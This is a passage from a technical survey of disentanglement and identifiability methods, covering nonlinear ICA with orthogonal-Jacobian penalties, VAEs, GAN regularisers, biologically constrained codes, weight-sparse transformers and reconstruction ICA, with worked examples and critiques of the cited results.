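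They also tested the contrast with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that map data to a simple distribution and give an exact likelihood. For 1,000 random conformal mixtures of two sources, the learned Darmois solutions all had a contrast clearly above zero. Adding the contrast to the training loss helped recover five and seven sources. When the true generators were random networks whose columns were not perpendicular, the Darmois solutions still typically had a higher contrast than the generators.

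These results exclude some false solutions but not all. Suppose a radius r and an angle θ produce the point x = r cos θ, y = r sin θ. The Jacobian's columns are (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ), which are perpendicular. If θ is uniform and r has a suitable distribution, x and y are independent standard Gaussians. Then (r, θ) and (x, y) are both pairs of independent factors with perpendicular effects on the same data.

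### Which generators allow recovery

In *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) examined how much a generator must be restricted for independence to determine the sources.

| Generator | Jacobian at each point | Recovery of independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The same invertible matrix everywhere | Yes, if at most one is Gaussian |
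| Conformal | A rotation or reflection times a scale factor | Yes, under mild conditions |
| Orthogonal | Perpendicular columns | Proved only in a local sense |
| Volume-preserving | Determinant of 1 | No |
| Any smooth invertible map | Any invertible matrix | No |

Liouville proved in the nineteenth century that, in three or more dimensions, conformal maps can only combine shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scalings and inversions, which swap the inside and outside of a sphere. A few numbers specify the whole map. Volume-preserving maps are far more flexible. In a square of uniformly distributed points, for example, we can rotate each circle around a centre by an angle that depends on its radius and falls to zero before the circles reach the square's edge. This preserves area and the uniform distribution but mixes the two coordinates.

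Generators with perpendicular columns lie between these extremes. Buchholz and colleagues prove that such a generator cannot be gradually deformed if its columns must stay perpendicular, the distribution of the data must stay the same, and the generator must stay fixed near the edges of the source range. The circle rotations show that this result does not hold for general maps. The theorem does not rule out a separate false solution that no gradual deformation can reach. The polar example extends to every smooth distribution that looks the same in all directions. Buchholz and colleagues regard these distributions as special cases and conjecture that recovery is possible for typical data.

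### Why variational autoencoders favour perpendicular columns

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that maps each input to a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors, and a decoder that reconstructs the input from a random sample of that distribution. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. A standard Gaussian has no preferred axes, yet VAEs often disentangle the factors of variation in simple images. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this to the encoder's diagonal covariance matrix, a simplification that lets each distribution stretch only along the latent axes.

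Let σᵢ² be the variance of a cloud along axis i, and γ the noise variance that the model assumes for the output. For small clouds, the noise along each axis adds σᵢ²‖Jᵢ‖²/(2γ) to the reconstruction loss, and the penalty for a narrow cloud is about −½ log σᵢ². The sum of these two terms is smallest at σᵢ² = γ/‖Jᵢ‖², where the total loss over all axes is log‖J₁‖ + log‖J₂‖ + … plus a constant. The IMA contrast contains the same log terms and a determinant term, which does not change when the latent axes rotate. The rotation that minimizes the loss therefore makes the columns Jᵢ perpendicular.

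In the running linear example, the penalty is log 5 = 1.61 for the columns (2, 1) and (1, 2), and log 3 = 1.10 for the perpendicular columns. Like PCA, a VAE would learn the perpendicular columns even if (2, 1) and (1, 2) had generated the data. *Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) proved the link to IMA for nonlinear VAEs whose decoders have almost no noise.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested this explanation by replacing the diagonal Gaussian in β-VAEs with a flexible distribution produced by a flow. β-VAEs put extra weight on matching the encoder's distributions to the prior. The flexible version should match the independent prior at least as well, but the disentanglement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites (simple white shapes) and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes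 (rendered objects). Four other metrics fell too. The β-VAE scores varied widely between the ten runs, and the new encoder may have changed training in other ways, but the results agree with the calculation.

### A theorem for dependent factors

Simon and colleagues also argue that perpendicular effects, rather than independence, should define factors. Hair length and gender, for example, are correlated but still different properties. Their theory has one result for independent factors and another for dependent ones. Both start from two generators, f and g, that produce the same data. The function h = f⁻¹ ∘ g converts the latents of g into those of f. If the Jacobians of both generators have perpendicular columns, the Jacobian of h at each point is a diagonal matrix times an orthogonal matrix R times another diagonal matrix. The factors are identifiable if h only reorders and rescales them,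 which happens if R is the same signed permutation everywhere.

The conformal case has a short proof when the sources are uniform on a cube. Because h is conformal, its Jacobian is a rotation or reflection times a scale factor. Because h also maps the uniform distribution on the cube to itself, it preserves volume, so the scale factor must be 1. A smooth map whose Jacobian is orthogonal everywhere is a rigid motion, and the only rigid motions that map a cube onto itself reorder its axes or flip them. Simon and colleagues offer this argument as a simpler proof for conformal maps in general. But making other distributions uniform requires rescaling each source separately, which generally makes the map no longer conformal, so the longer proof by Buchholz and colleagues is still needed.

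For dependent factors, the theorem replaces independence with the assumption that all combinations of factor values are possible, though some may be rare. Each factor has a bounded range, so the possible combinations fill a cube once each factor is rescaled. For example, a ball on a rectangular field can have any horizontal position with any vertical one, but it can reach the largest distance from the centre only in the directions of the corners. The assumption therefore holds for Cartesian coordinates but not for polar ones, regardless of how likely each position is.

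The proof works inwards from the boundary of the cube:

1. The function h maps the cube onto itself, so it maps faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
2. On a face, h cannot turn a direction that lies within the face into one that leaves it. This forces one column of R to lie along a coordinate axis.
3. Several faces meet at each edge, and together they force R to be a signed permutation there. R cannot jump from one signed permutation to another, so it is constant along the edge.
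4. At a corner, one edge runs in each coordinate direction. All derivatives of R with respect to a single factor are therefore zero.
5. Two further assumptions extend this from the corner to the whole cube.

One assumption is that the generators are real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series. Such a function is determined everywhere by its behaviour in any small region, so R is constant if all its derivatives are zero at one point. The other assumption is that there is no purely joint variation, meaning that if all the derivatives of R with respect to single factors are zero at a point, the mixed derivatives must be zero there too. This rules out, for example, an R that rotates two factors by the angle u₁u₂(1 − u₁)(1 − u₂), where u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1, since that angle is zero along every edge of the square but not inside it.

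Simon and colleagues justify the condition by arguing that an effect that appears only when several factors change together would belong to none of them. But the proof depends on the condition much more than this argument suggests. For any two generators that meet the other assumptions, the single-factor derivatives vanish at a corner, by step 4. The condition then holds if and only if R is constant, which is the theorem's conclusion. In effect, the condition assumes that no two permitted generators give competing explanations.

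Without this condition, the result for dependent factors is false. A square metal plate whose conductivity varies smoothly gives a counterexample. The left edge is hot, the right edge is cold, and the other two are insulated. Heat flows at right angles to the lines of equal temperature, so temperature and flow line form a system of perpendicular coordinates, and every temperature occurs on every flow line. Horizontal and vertical position are also perpendicular coordinates that can take every combination of values, and for most patterns of conductivity the two systems differ. If points are spread evenly over the plate, requiring independent factors selects horizontal and vertical position. If the factors may be dependent, there is no basis for choosing between the two systems.

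The result for independent factors allows unbounded ranges and requires that at most one factor is Gaussian. It also restricts how the generator behaves at extreme factor values. After each factor is converted to its percentile, the generator must extend smoothly to the boundary of the unit cube, up to a possible rotation of the latents, and every factor must still have an effect there. This excludes the polar example, in which the angle has no effect at radius zero and the Gaussian coordinates go to infinity. But it also excludes linear mixtures of unbounded sources, so the theorem does not cover all of linear ICA.

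Neither result contradicts the earlier impossibility theorems, although Simon and colleagues present their work as a challenge to them. Those theorems allow any smooth invertible generator, and the alternatives constructed in their proofs generally lack perpendicular columns. Locatello and colleagues had concluded that unsupervised disentanglement needs assumptions about the models and the data, and the new theorem specifies some of these assumptions.

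### Tests with normalizing flows

Simon and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors, which were either independent or strongly dependent. Half of the generators were conformal. The others had Jacobians with perpendicular columns but were not conformal, and combined transformations such as polar and elliptic coordinates. For each setting, they trained 30 flows with the IMA penalty and 30 without it, 720 in all. The flows fitted the data about equally well with or without the penalty, but only those trained with it usually recovered the factors.

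The table gives average scores for six independent factors. The mean correlation is the average correlation between each true factor and the one latent paired with it. The mutual information gap measures how much more the best latent reveals about a factor than the second best. The disentanglement score measures whether each latent predicts only one factor. The β-TCVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on dependence between latents.

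| Model | Mean correlation | Mutual information gap | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without the penalty | 0.709 | 0.076 | 0.147 |
| Flow with the penalty | 0.958 | 0.614 | 0.889 |
| VAE | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.482 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.888 | 0.328 | 0.677 |

A correlation of 0.709 is poor, because completely mixing two uncorrelated factors of equal variance, by rotating them 45°, still gives results that each have a correlation of 0.71 with each factor. The failure is clearer in the other two scores. The VAEs score in between, as we would expect from their weaker pull towards perpendicular columns.

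The penalty worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones, which is surprising given the metal plate. The training setup may have supplied some of the missing information, because the learned latent distribution always included an independent component and the flow that modelled the dependence was fairly small. Simon and colleagues also describe an extra loss that keeps points near the boundary within the expected range, which requires some knowledge of that range. They report that training can succeed without this loss but is more likely to get stuck in solutions where the latent space folds over itself. Recovery was worse with nine factors, and computing the full Jacobian at every step takes too much computation for images.

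### Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021) had already avoided that heavy computation in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*. They applied a similar penalty to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Their penalty, OroJaR, is the sum of (JᵢᵀJⱼ)² over all pairs of different latents, and they applied it to the outputs of several early layers.

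The penalty can be estimated without computing J. Let v be a vector whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. The squared length of Jv is the sum of the squared column lengths, which does not depend on v, plus the terms vᵢvⱼJᵢᵀJⱼ for all pairs of different latents. If the columns are perpendicular, the squared length is the same for every v. Otherwise, its variance is twice the penalty. The change in the generator's output after a small step along v, divided by the step size, approximates Jv, so each sample needs only one extra run of the generator.

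Wei and colleagues compared OroJaR with an unmodified GAN and two other methods, SeFa and the Hessian Penalty. SeFa takes perpendicular directions from the first layer's weights after training, while the Hessian Penalty penalizes the mixed second derivatives of each output value. The main measure was variation predictability, which is how accurately a classifier can identify which latent changed between two images. The Shoes dataset contains shoe photographs and outlines, and the CLEVR datasets contain rendered objects.

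| Method | Shoes | CLEVR, four factors | CLEVR, ten factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GAN | 15.5 | 27.2 | 25.5 |
| SeFa | 24.1 | 58.4 | 30.9 |
| Hessian Penalty | 28.6 | 71.3 | 42.9 |
| OroJaR | 32.3 | 76.9 | 48.8 |

OroJaR had the best score on each dataset, but its images were less realistic than those of the unmodified GAN. On a standard measure, the distance from real images rose from 10.8 to 16.1 for the shoes and from 5.5 to 10.7 for the ten-factor scenes. On dSprites, applying the penalty to the first four layers worked best, raising predictability from 30.9 to 54.7. Adding the fifth layer lowered it to 52.3.

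These scores are only indirect evidence that the method found the true factors, because a classifier could also easily recognise a latent that always changed size and position together. Unlike the IMA contrast, the penalty also falls when the columns simply become shorter. This may help explain why the trained generators switched off unneeded latents, which is useful but different from making the active ones perpendicular. When Wei and colleagues searched for directions in BigGAN, a pretrained image generator, OroJaR and the Hessian Penalty found almost the same directions for rotating a dog and changing its nose, with cosines of 0.99.

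### Are the assumptions plausible for images and text?

For some image factors, perpendicular effects are a reasonable assumption. The colours of two objects that do not overlap affect different pixels, so their effects are exactly perpendicular. The assumption fails for other familiar factors. Moving a long diagonal bar to the right changes almost the same pixels as moving it up or down, so the effects of horizontal and vertical position are nearly parallel or opposite. Brighter lighting and lighter skin also change many of the same pixels in the same direction.

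The angles also depend on how the output is measured. In the linear example, doubling the units of one measurement means the columns are no longer perpendicular. Raw pixel values are only one way to measure an image, and reweighting a colour channel could change which factors count as perpendicular.

Simon and colleagues respond to such doubts by treating perpendicular effects as part of the definition of a factor, so nobody needs to verify them for a particular dataset. This is consistent, but the recovered factors may not be the ones people would name. For the diagonal bar, the definition would favour movement along and across the bar over horizontal and vertical movement.

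The other assumptions are easier to satisfy in synthetic datasets, whose designers often include every combination of factors. In photographs of faces, hair colour has no effect when hair length is zero, which violates the requirement that each factor still matters at the extremes of the others. Objects that hide one another produce abrupt changes in the image, but the theorem assumes real-analytic generators. An approximate version of the theorem might still hold, but Simon and colleagues do not prove one.

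Text fits the theory less well. Words are discrete, so the output has no Jacobian unless we replace it with something continuous, such as word probabilities or a network's activations. The angles between effects then depend on that choice. Many properties of text are categories that don't vary smoothly, and grammar forbids some combinations. For example, verb tense has no effect in a phrase without a verb. Superposition in a language model would also violate the theory's assumptions, because the feature directions would overlap and the activations would no longer determine the latents uniquely. None of the experiments by Gresele, Simon, Wei and their colleagues used text.

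## Orthogonal, non-negative and sparse weights inside a network

The Jacobian penalties in the previous section constrain a whole generator, but researchers have also constrained the weights or activations of individual layers. They first made weights orthogonal to keep training stable, in recurrent networks and later in GAN discriminators. An orthogonal layer can stabilize training whether or not its units represent meaningful features, so stable training is not evidence of disentanglement.

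### A face generator with orthogonal weights

StyleGAN is a GAN that produces realistic faces. It converts a random vector into a latent code w, and learned linear maps convert w into a style vector for each layer. The entries s₁, s₂, … of this vector scale the layer's input channels. The second version of StyleGAN then normalises the scaled weights, so a change to one style entry affects all of them. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Disentangling Latent Space for Unsupervised Semantic Face Editing*, argued that this makes it harder to edit one facial attribute without changing others. They built each layer's weight matrix as

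W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … = U diag(s) Vᵀ,

where the learned vectors uₙ and vₙ are the columns of U and V. Each style entry now sets the strength of one matrix, uₙvₙᵀ. However, one of these matrices could still equal a weighted sum of two others, in which case different style vectors would produce the same weights. To prevent this, they added the penalty ‖UᵀU − I‖ + ‖VᵀV − I‖ to the generator's loss.

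When the penalty is zero, the distance between two weight matrices equals the distance between the style vectors that produced them, so different styles always give different weights. But the image depends nonlinearly on the weights, so perpendicular changes to the weights don't necessarily change separate attributes. The penalty also leaves the axes of w undetermined, because we can rotate w and undo the rotation in the linear maps that produce the styles.

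Liu and colleagues edit a face by moving w in a random direction perpendicular to it. In the examples they show, a step often changes only the hairstyle or the pose. In an edit that added eyeglasses, 45% of the style entries in the nine affected layers changed by at least half of their value, and only 14% changed by a tenth or less. The penalty separates the effects of the style entries on the weights, but a single attribute involves thousands of entries. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the attributes come from w instead.

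They trained several versions of the generator on photographs of faces. Some also had two latent codes, one mainly for outlines and the other mainly for colour and lighting. They applied the penalty only to the coarse layers because applying it to the fine layers greatly reduced performance. In the table, the image distance measures how far generated images are from real ones, and the path length measures how much the image changes after a small step in latent space. Lower values are better for both measures.

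| Weights | One code: image distance | One code: path length | Two codes: image distance | Two codes: path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.82 | 130.86 | 5.51 | 0.68 |
| Decomposed | 3.47 | 113.74 | 5.53 | 0.64 |
| Decomposed, with penalty | 3.83 | 101.40 | 10.13 | 0.42 |

With one code, the penalty shortened the path by 11% and made the images slightly less realistic. With two codes, it shortened the path by a third but nearly doubled the distance from real images, a larger loss of quality than the "slight" one Liu and colleagues describe.

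The much larger drop between the two architectures is hard to interpret. With one code, each step is a fixed fraction of the distance between two random codes, while with two codes it is a fixed fraction of a unit vector, which may be far shorter than that distance. Path length is also an indirect measure of disentanglement, since a generator that always produced the same face would score zero. Liu and colleagues attribute some very short paths for the second code to a lack of variety in the images. The main evidence that attributes change separately is therefore the example pictures.

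### Degenerate solutions

An orthogonality term can also apply to a network's outputs. Burns, Sarna and colleagues tried this in *Unsupervised Disentanglement without Autoencoding* (2021) with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image and dissimilar vectors to different images. Their images showed a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. They split the output into two sub-embeddings of eight numbers each, hoping one would encode the digit and the other the background. The orthogonality term was the sum of the absolute cosines between the first sub-embedding of one image and the second sub-embedding of another.

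The network can satisfy this term without separating anything. Suppose the first sub-embedding is (a, 0) and the second is (0, a), where a contains four numbers that describe both the digit and the background. Every dot product between the two is zero, although they contain the same information. The second sub-embedding is a rotated copy of the first. The contrastive loss doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on dot products within each sub-embedding, which a rotation preserves. One sub-embedding could also become a random vector that carries no information about the image. Burns and colleagues found signs of such degenerate solutions in their experiments.

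To fix this, they randomly reordered the entries of one sub-embedding before computing the cosines. This prevents the trick with (a, 0) and (0, a), but it also makes the term less informative. If the entries of both vectors average zero, the squared cosine after a random reordering is 1/7 on average, regardless of what the vectors encode.

Burns and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on each sub-embedding. The table compares the results with a supervised network that shows ideal separation. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

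| Method | Digit, from first half | Digit, from second half | Background, from first half | Background, from second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 97.3 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 64.5 |
| Orthogonality, weak | 76.6 | 73.2 | 48.4 | 54.0 |
| Orthogonality with reordering, strong | 88.0 | 82.2 | 56.9 | 60.0 |
| Hessian term, strong | 74.7 | 57.5 | 42.4 | 50.9 |

With the orthogonality term, both halves still encoded both factors. Reordering mainly preserved information that the strong term would otherwise have destroyed. The Hessian term, which penalises interactions between the two halves in the contrastive loss, separated the factors somewhat more but reduced accuracy. One half was better for digits and the other for backgrounds in four of five runs with the Hessian term, but only one of five with the orthogonality term.

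Rotated copies are impossible if the vectors have no negative entries and their coordinates have a fixed meaning. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if no coordinate is positive in both. *On the Effects of Irrelevant Variables in Treatment Effect Estimation* (Khan, Schaffernicht and Stork, 2024) uses this property in a penalty. Its model predicts how a treatment affects a person, with separate encoders for different groups of input variables, including irrelevant ones. For each encoder, the method averages the absolute weights attached to each input variable to form a vector, then penalises the dot products between the encoders' vectors. The penalty is zero only if no two encoders use the same variable.

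An encoder that did not use its input would also satisfy this penalty, so the model must reconstruct all the variables from the encoders' outputs. As Khan and colleagues added irrelevant variables, the model's prediction errors rose less than those of earlier methods. But the approach assumes that each factor already has its own input variables, which is not true of pixels or of activations in superposition.

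### Why non-negative activity can fix the axes

Non-negativity can also help when the inputs are mixed. Neurons in the brain cannot fire at negative rates, and both firing and maintaining connections use energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) showed in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that constraints based on these facts can make each neuron in a linear network respond to a single factor.

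Let e be a vector of independent factors, each with mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The network receives the mixture x = De, where the columns of D are orthogonal and have equal length. PCA cannot find the factors because they all contribute the same variance. The neurons' activities are z = Me + b, and a linear readout with weights W must reconstruct x exactly. The network minimises its mean squared activity, E‖z‖², for a fixed squared norm of the readout weights, ‖W‖².

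The activity cost has two parts, the variances of the neurons and their squared means:

E‖z‖² = σ²‖M‖² + ‖b‖².

Suppose M stretches the space of factors by λ₁, λ₂, … along perpendicular directions. The variance is then proportional to λ₁² + λ₂² + …. The readout has to undo the stretching, so its penalty is proportional to 1/λ₁² + 1/λ₂² + …. For a given readout penalty, the variance is smallest when all the λs are equal. With as many neurons as factors, M is then an orthogonal matrix times a constant. The penalties on variance and the readout therefore produce orthogonality without an explicit constraint, but they are the same for every rotation.

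The second part of the activity cost determines the rotation. Since the factors are independent, they can all take their most unfavourable values at once. To keep neuron j from going negative, its bias must be at least bⱼ = a(|Mⱼ₁| + |Mⱼ₂| + …). Squaring this gives

bⱼ² = a²(Mⱼ₁² + Mⱼ₂² + …) + a² × (the sum of |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ| over all k ≠ l).

The first term, summed over the neurons, is again the same for every rotation. The second is zero only if each neuron responds to at most one factor, so the solution that minimizes the total is disentangled.

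The two uniform factors from the section on ICA have unit variance and range from −√3 to √3. If each neuron encodes one factor, both biases are √3 and the total activity cost is 8, with 2 from the variances and 6 from the squared biases. If we rotate the code by 45°, each neuron encodes a sum or difference of the factors divided by √2. Its lowest value before the bias is −√6, so the squared biases contribute 12 and the total rises to 14. For a rotation by any angle t, the total is 8 + 6|sin 2t|. The activity cost has the same role as kurtosis in ICA, but it depends on the range of the factors instead of the shape of their distributions.

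The theorem originally covered any non-negative representation, but Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted that this was a mistake. Whittington and colleagues' corrected version requires the activities to be linear functions of the factors and gives a counterexample for nonlinear ones. The counterexample encodes a quantity u with two neurons, one active at strength u when u is positive and the other at strength −u when u is negative. This code needs no bias, and its activity cost is the average of u². If u and v are the factors e₁ and e₂ rotated by 45°, then u² + v² = e₁² + e₂², so the mixed code has the same activity cost as an aligned code of the same kind, and the rotation is again undetermined. For two factors between −1 and 1, this activity cost is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same readout cost.

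This matters because many networks use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and can produce such a code. The evidence for these networks is only experimental. Whittington and colleagues first trained networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent, uniform factors. With all the constraints, the networks developed separate groups of neurons for the factors. Removing any one constraint produced neurons that mixed factors, and penalties for sparse activity did not separate the factors.

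Deeper ReLU networks also separated the factors, even though the theorem doesn't cover them. When the inputs were cubed, only the later layers separated the factors, which fits the idea that a network must represent them roughly linearly before it can separate them. In VAEs trained on images of simple 3D objects, adding a ReLU to the latent variables improved disentanglement scores, as did a stronger penalty on the weights.

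### When the factors are not independent

The derivation uses independence mainly to ensure that the factors can reach their extreme values together. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, found the exact condition for linear networks. Subtract the mean from each factor, and choose its sign so that its range extends at least as far above zero as below. The cheapest code then has one factor per neuron if and only if every possible weight vector w that combines several factors satisfies

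(min w·s)² + (the sum of wⱼwₖ cov(sⱼ, sₖ) over all j ≠ k) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)² + ….

Here s is the vector of factors, and each minimum is over the whole dataset. The left side describes a neuron that mixes the factors, and the right side describes a separate neuron for each factor. If two factors are never low at the same time, a mixed neuron needs only a small bias and may incur a smaller penalty.

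For two uncorrelated factors that range from −√3 to √3, the condition involves the largest circle that fits inside the square of possible values. The factors separate if the smallest convex shape around the data contains this circle. We can therefore cut all four corners off the square equally until it becomes a regular octagon, and the factors will still separate. With deeper cuts, mixed neurons are more efficient. Correlations turn the circle into an ellipse, but they don't cause mixing as long as the data include all four corners. Unlike ICA, this approach can therefore recover some correlated factors exactly.

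This result does not need the extra condition on joint variation that Simon and colleagues' theorem for dependent factors requires, because the network is linear and Dorrell and colleagues compare costs directly.

The theory also implies that rare combinations matter as much as common ones. In one test, removing a single data point from a corner changed the best code from separate to mixed. This sensitivity comes from requiring perfect reconstruction. If the network is allowed to make small errors, it ignores very rare points.

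Dorrell and colleagues found similar patterns in nonlinear networks. One network was given an image with a single bright pixel and trained to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in that region it was. When the two answers were independent, separate neurons encoded them. Removing the corner combinations from the training data caused much more mixing than adding correlations that still allowed every combination. An image autoencoder that used a different method to encourage disentanglement behaved similarly.

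They also applied the theory to conflicting recordings from rats. In one experiment, some neurons that encode position continued to encode only position when researchers added rewards, but in another they responded to both position and reward. In a simulation, neurons encoded position and reward separately as long as rewards appeared at random places in at least some rooms, and mixed the two only when rewards were in fixed places in every room.

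These results assume that the factors have perpendicular effects on the data. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) extended the exact condition to any linear mixture with independent columns in *Convex Efficient Coding*. If two factors have similar effects, the penalty on the weights favours similar encodings, which can change whether the factors separate or mix.

Their proof describes a code by the dot products between its activity vectors for every pair of inputs. Both costs depend only on these dot products, which do not change when the code is rotated. Non-negativity makes the individual neurons meaningful because, if their responses differ enough from one another, the dot products determine them uniquely. The proof does not provide a practical training method, because optimising over the dot products of non-negative vectors is computationally intractable in general.

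### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Sparse weights can also give a network preferred axes. The 2 × 2 identity matrix has two non-zero entries, but after a 45° rotation it has four. A network limited to a few non-zero weights therefore cannot rotate its activations freely. The limit also discourages spreading a concept over many coordinates, because each connection needs a non-zero weight.

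Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code under this constraint. After every optimiser step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each location to be non-zero. Because they set the number of non-zero weights directly, they could make the models wider without increasing it. A wider model has room for more perpendicular directions, so this may reduce superposition as well as fix the axes.

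To test whether the models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and connections) that could still perform it when every other unit's activation was replaced with its average. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction loss.

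The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions, uses the first neuron to find the quotation mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit's nine connections are among the 41 that link its main components to the rest of the network.

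Another circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused mistakes in the sparse model. These successful predictions are stronger evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit. But the explanation covers only part of a larger structure. The six main channels have 283 connections, and the units left out of the description have another 1,217.

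The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Making the weights sparser yields smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model improves both, but Gao and colleagues struggled to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. More complex concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other roles. The researchers do not expect the method to produce frontier models.

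They also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one, by training the sparse model together with maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon.

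### Do the sparse circuits describe the full model?

A small circuit that performs a task may not work the same way as the full model. The search for circuits is a form of training, since it selects units that give a low loss on the task, so it could find a solution that the full model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting a circuit severely damages performance. This means that the circuit's units matter, but the explanation of them could still be wrong. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues on simple language tasks, such as matching a pronoun to a name, but also presents four lines of evidence that the circuits misrepresent the model's computations.

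Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights rather than circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero, found the places in a text where this most changed the model's predictions, and asked a language model to write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25%. The rule could apply to at most half of all positions.

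The strictest test used ten separate pieces of new text. In that test, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues had a reliable rule. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori had trained on children's stories, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. It was 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because they share an architecture and training data. Part of the gap may still come from the measurement, since individual weights in dense models usually have smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from noise. In the sparse models, only about a quarter of the weights with large effects had reliable rules, and these rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

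Arora and colleagues found compact circuits among the neurons of an ordinary language model, without sparse training. The advantage of sparse weights is that they also leave few connections between units, which makes it easier to trace how one unit affects another.

### Separating one chosen feature with noise

Making all features perpendicular would require giving up most of those in superposition. A method proposed in 2026, selective orthogonalisation by noise injection, aims to make other features perpendicular to just one chosen feature. During further training, it adds random noise to the activations along that feature's direction. The noise is strongest when an activation vector overlaps heavily with the direction, positively or negatively, and zero when the vector is perpendicular to the direction or matches it exactly. The noise makes other overlapping features harder to reconstruct,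 so training turns them away from the chosen direction.

So far, the method has been shown to work only in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. One test started from that model's pentagon of five features. After training with noise, the chosen feature was perpendicular to the other remaining features, but two of the five had disappeared. This happened because giving one feature a line to itself leaves only the perpendicular line for the others, and that line has room for just two features pointing in opposite directions.

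In larger toy models, with up to 1,600 features, the method also brought the other features closer to perpendicular to the chosen one. It stopped working when more than about one feature was active at a time on average, because the noise then also disrupted the chosen feature. This could be a serious problem in language models, where one sentence can involve grammar, topic and tone. Nobody has yet reported a test on a language model, or shown that the separation makes it easier to remove or control a concept.

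## From independent components to sparse autoencoders

ICA cannot find more features than the data have dimensions, so it cannot fully describe a network in superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can, because it may have many more atoms than dimensions. A few changes turn ICA's objective into that of an SAE, and each loosens or replaces the orthogonality constraint. Le, Karpenko and colleagues (2011), in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, wrote the earlier methods in a common form that makes these changes easy to follow.

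### Replacing the constraint with a reconstruction error

Let x be a whitened input with d dimensions, and let W have n rows w₁, …, wₙ, one for each feature. In this form, ICA minimises the average of

g(w₁ᵀx) + … + g(wₙᵀx), subject to WWᵀ = I,

where g is a sparsity cost such as FastICA's log cosh. Without the constraint, the best solution would be W = 0. Fixing only the length of each row would not be enough, because every row could then converge on the same sparse feature. Perpendicular rows prevent both problems, but d dimensions have room for only d of them, which rules out n > d.

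Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field applied to natural images in 1996 and extended to overcomplete dictionaries in 1997, drops the constraint. It gives each input its own code z and rebuilds the input from a dictionary D, whose columns are the atoms. It minimises the average of

λ‖Dz − x‖² + g(z₁) + … + g(zₙ), with a limit on the length of each atom.

The reconstruction error now prevents the features from collapsing, and the length limit stops the method from shrinking the code while stretching the atoms. The dictionary can have any number of atoms. But z no longer has a formula, so it must be found by a separate optimisation for each input. Comon's theorem also no longer applies.

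Le and colleagues' reconstruction ICA restores the formula. It sets z = Wx and D = Wᵀ, and minimises the average of

λ‖WᵀWx − x‖² + g(w₁ᵀx) + … + g(wₙᵀx).

The reconstruction error is the squared length of (WᵀW − I)x. For whitened data, its average is ‖WᵀW − I‖², the soft orthogonality penalty from the first section. If n is at most d and λ grows without limit, the method becomes ordinary ICA. If n exceeds d, the penalty can still reach zero, because the d columns of W can be orthonormal even though its n rows cannot.

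Standard optimisers can handle this objective. Learning six times as many features as dimensions from 16-by-16-pixel image patches took one hour, compared with two days for an earlier form of overcomplete ICA. The method also tolerates unwhitened images, from which ordinary ICA learned mostly noise.

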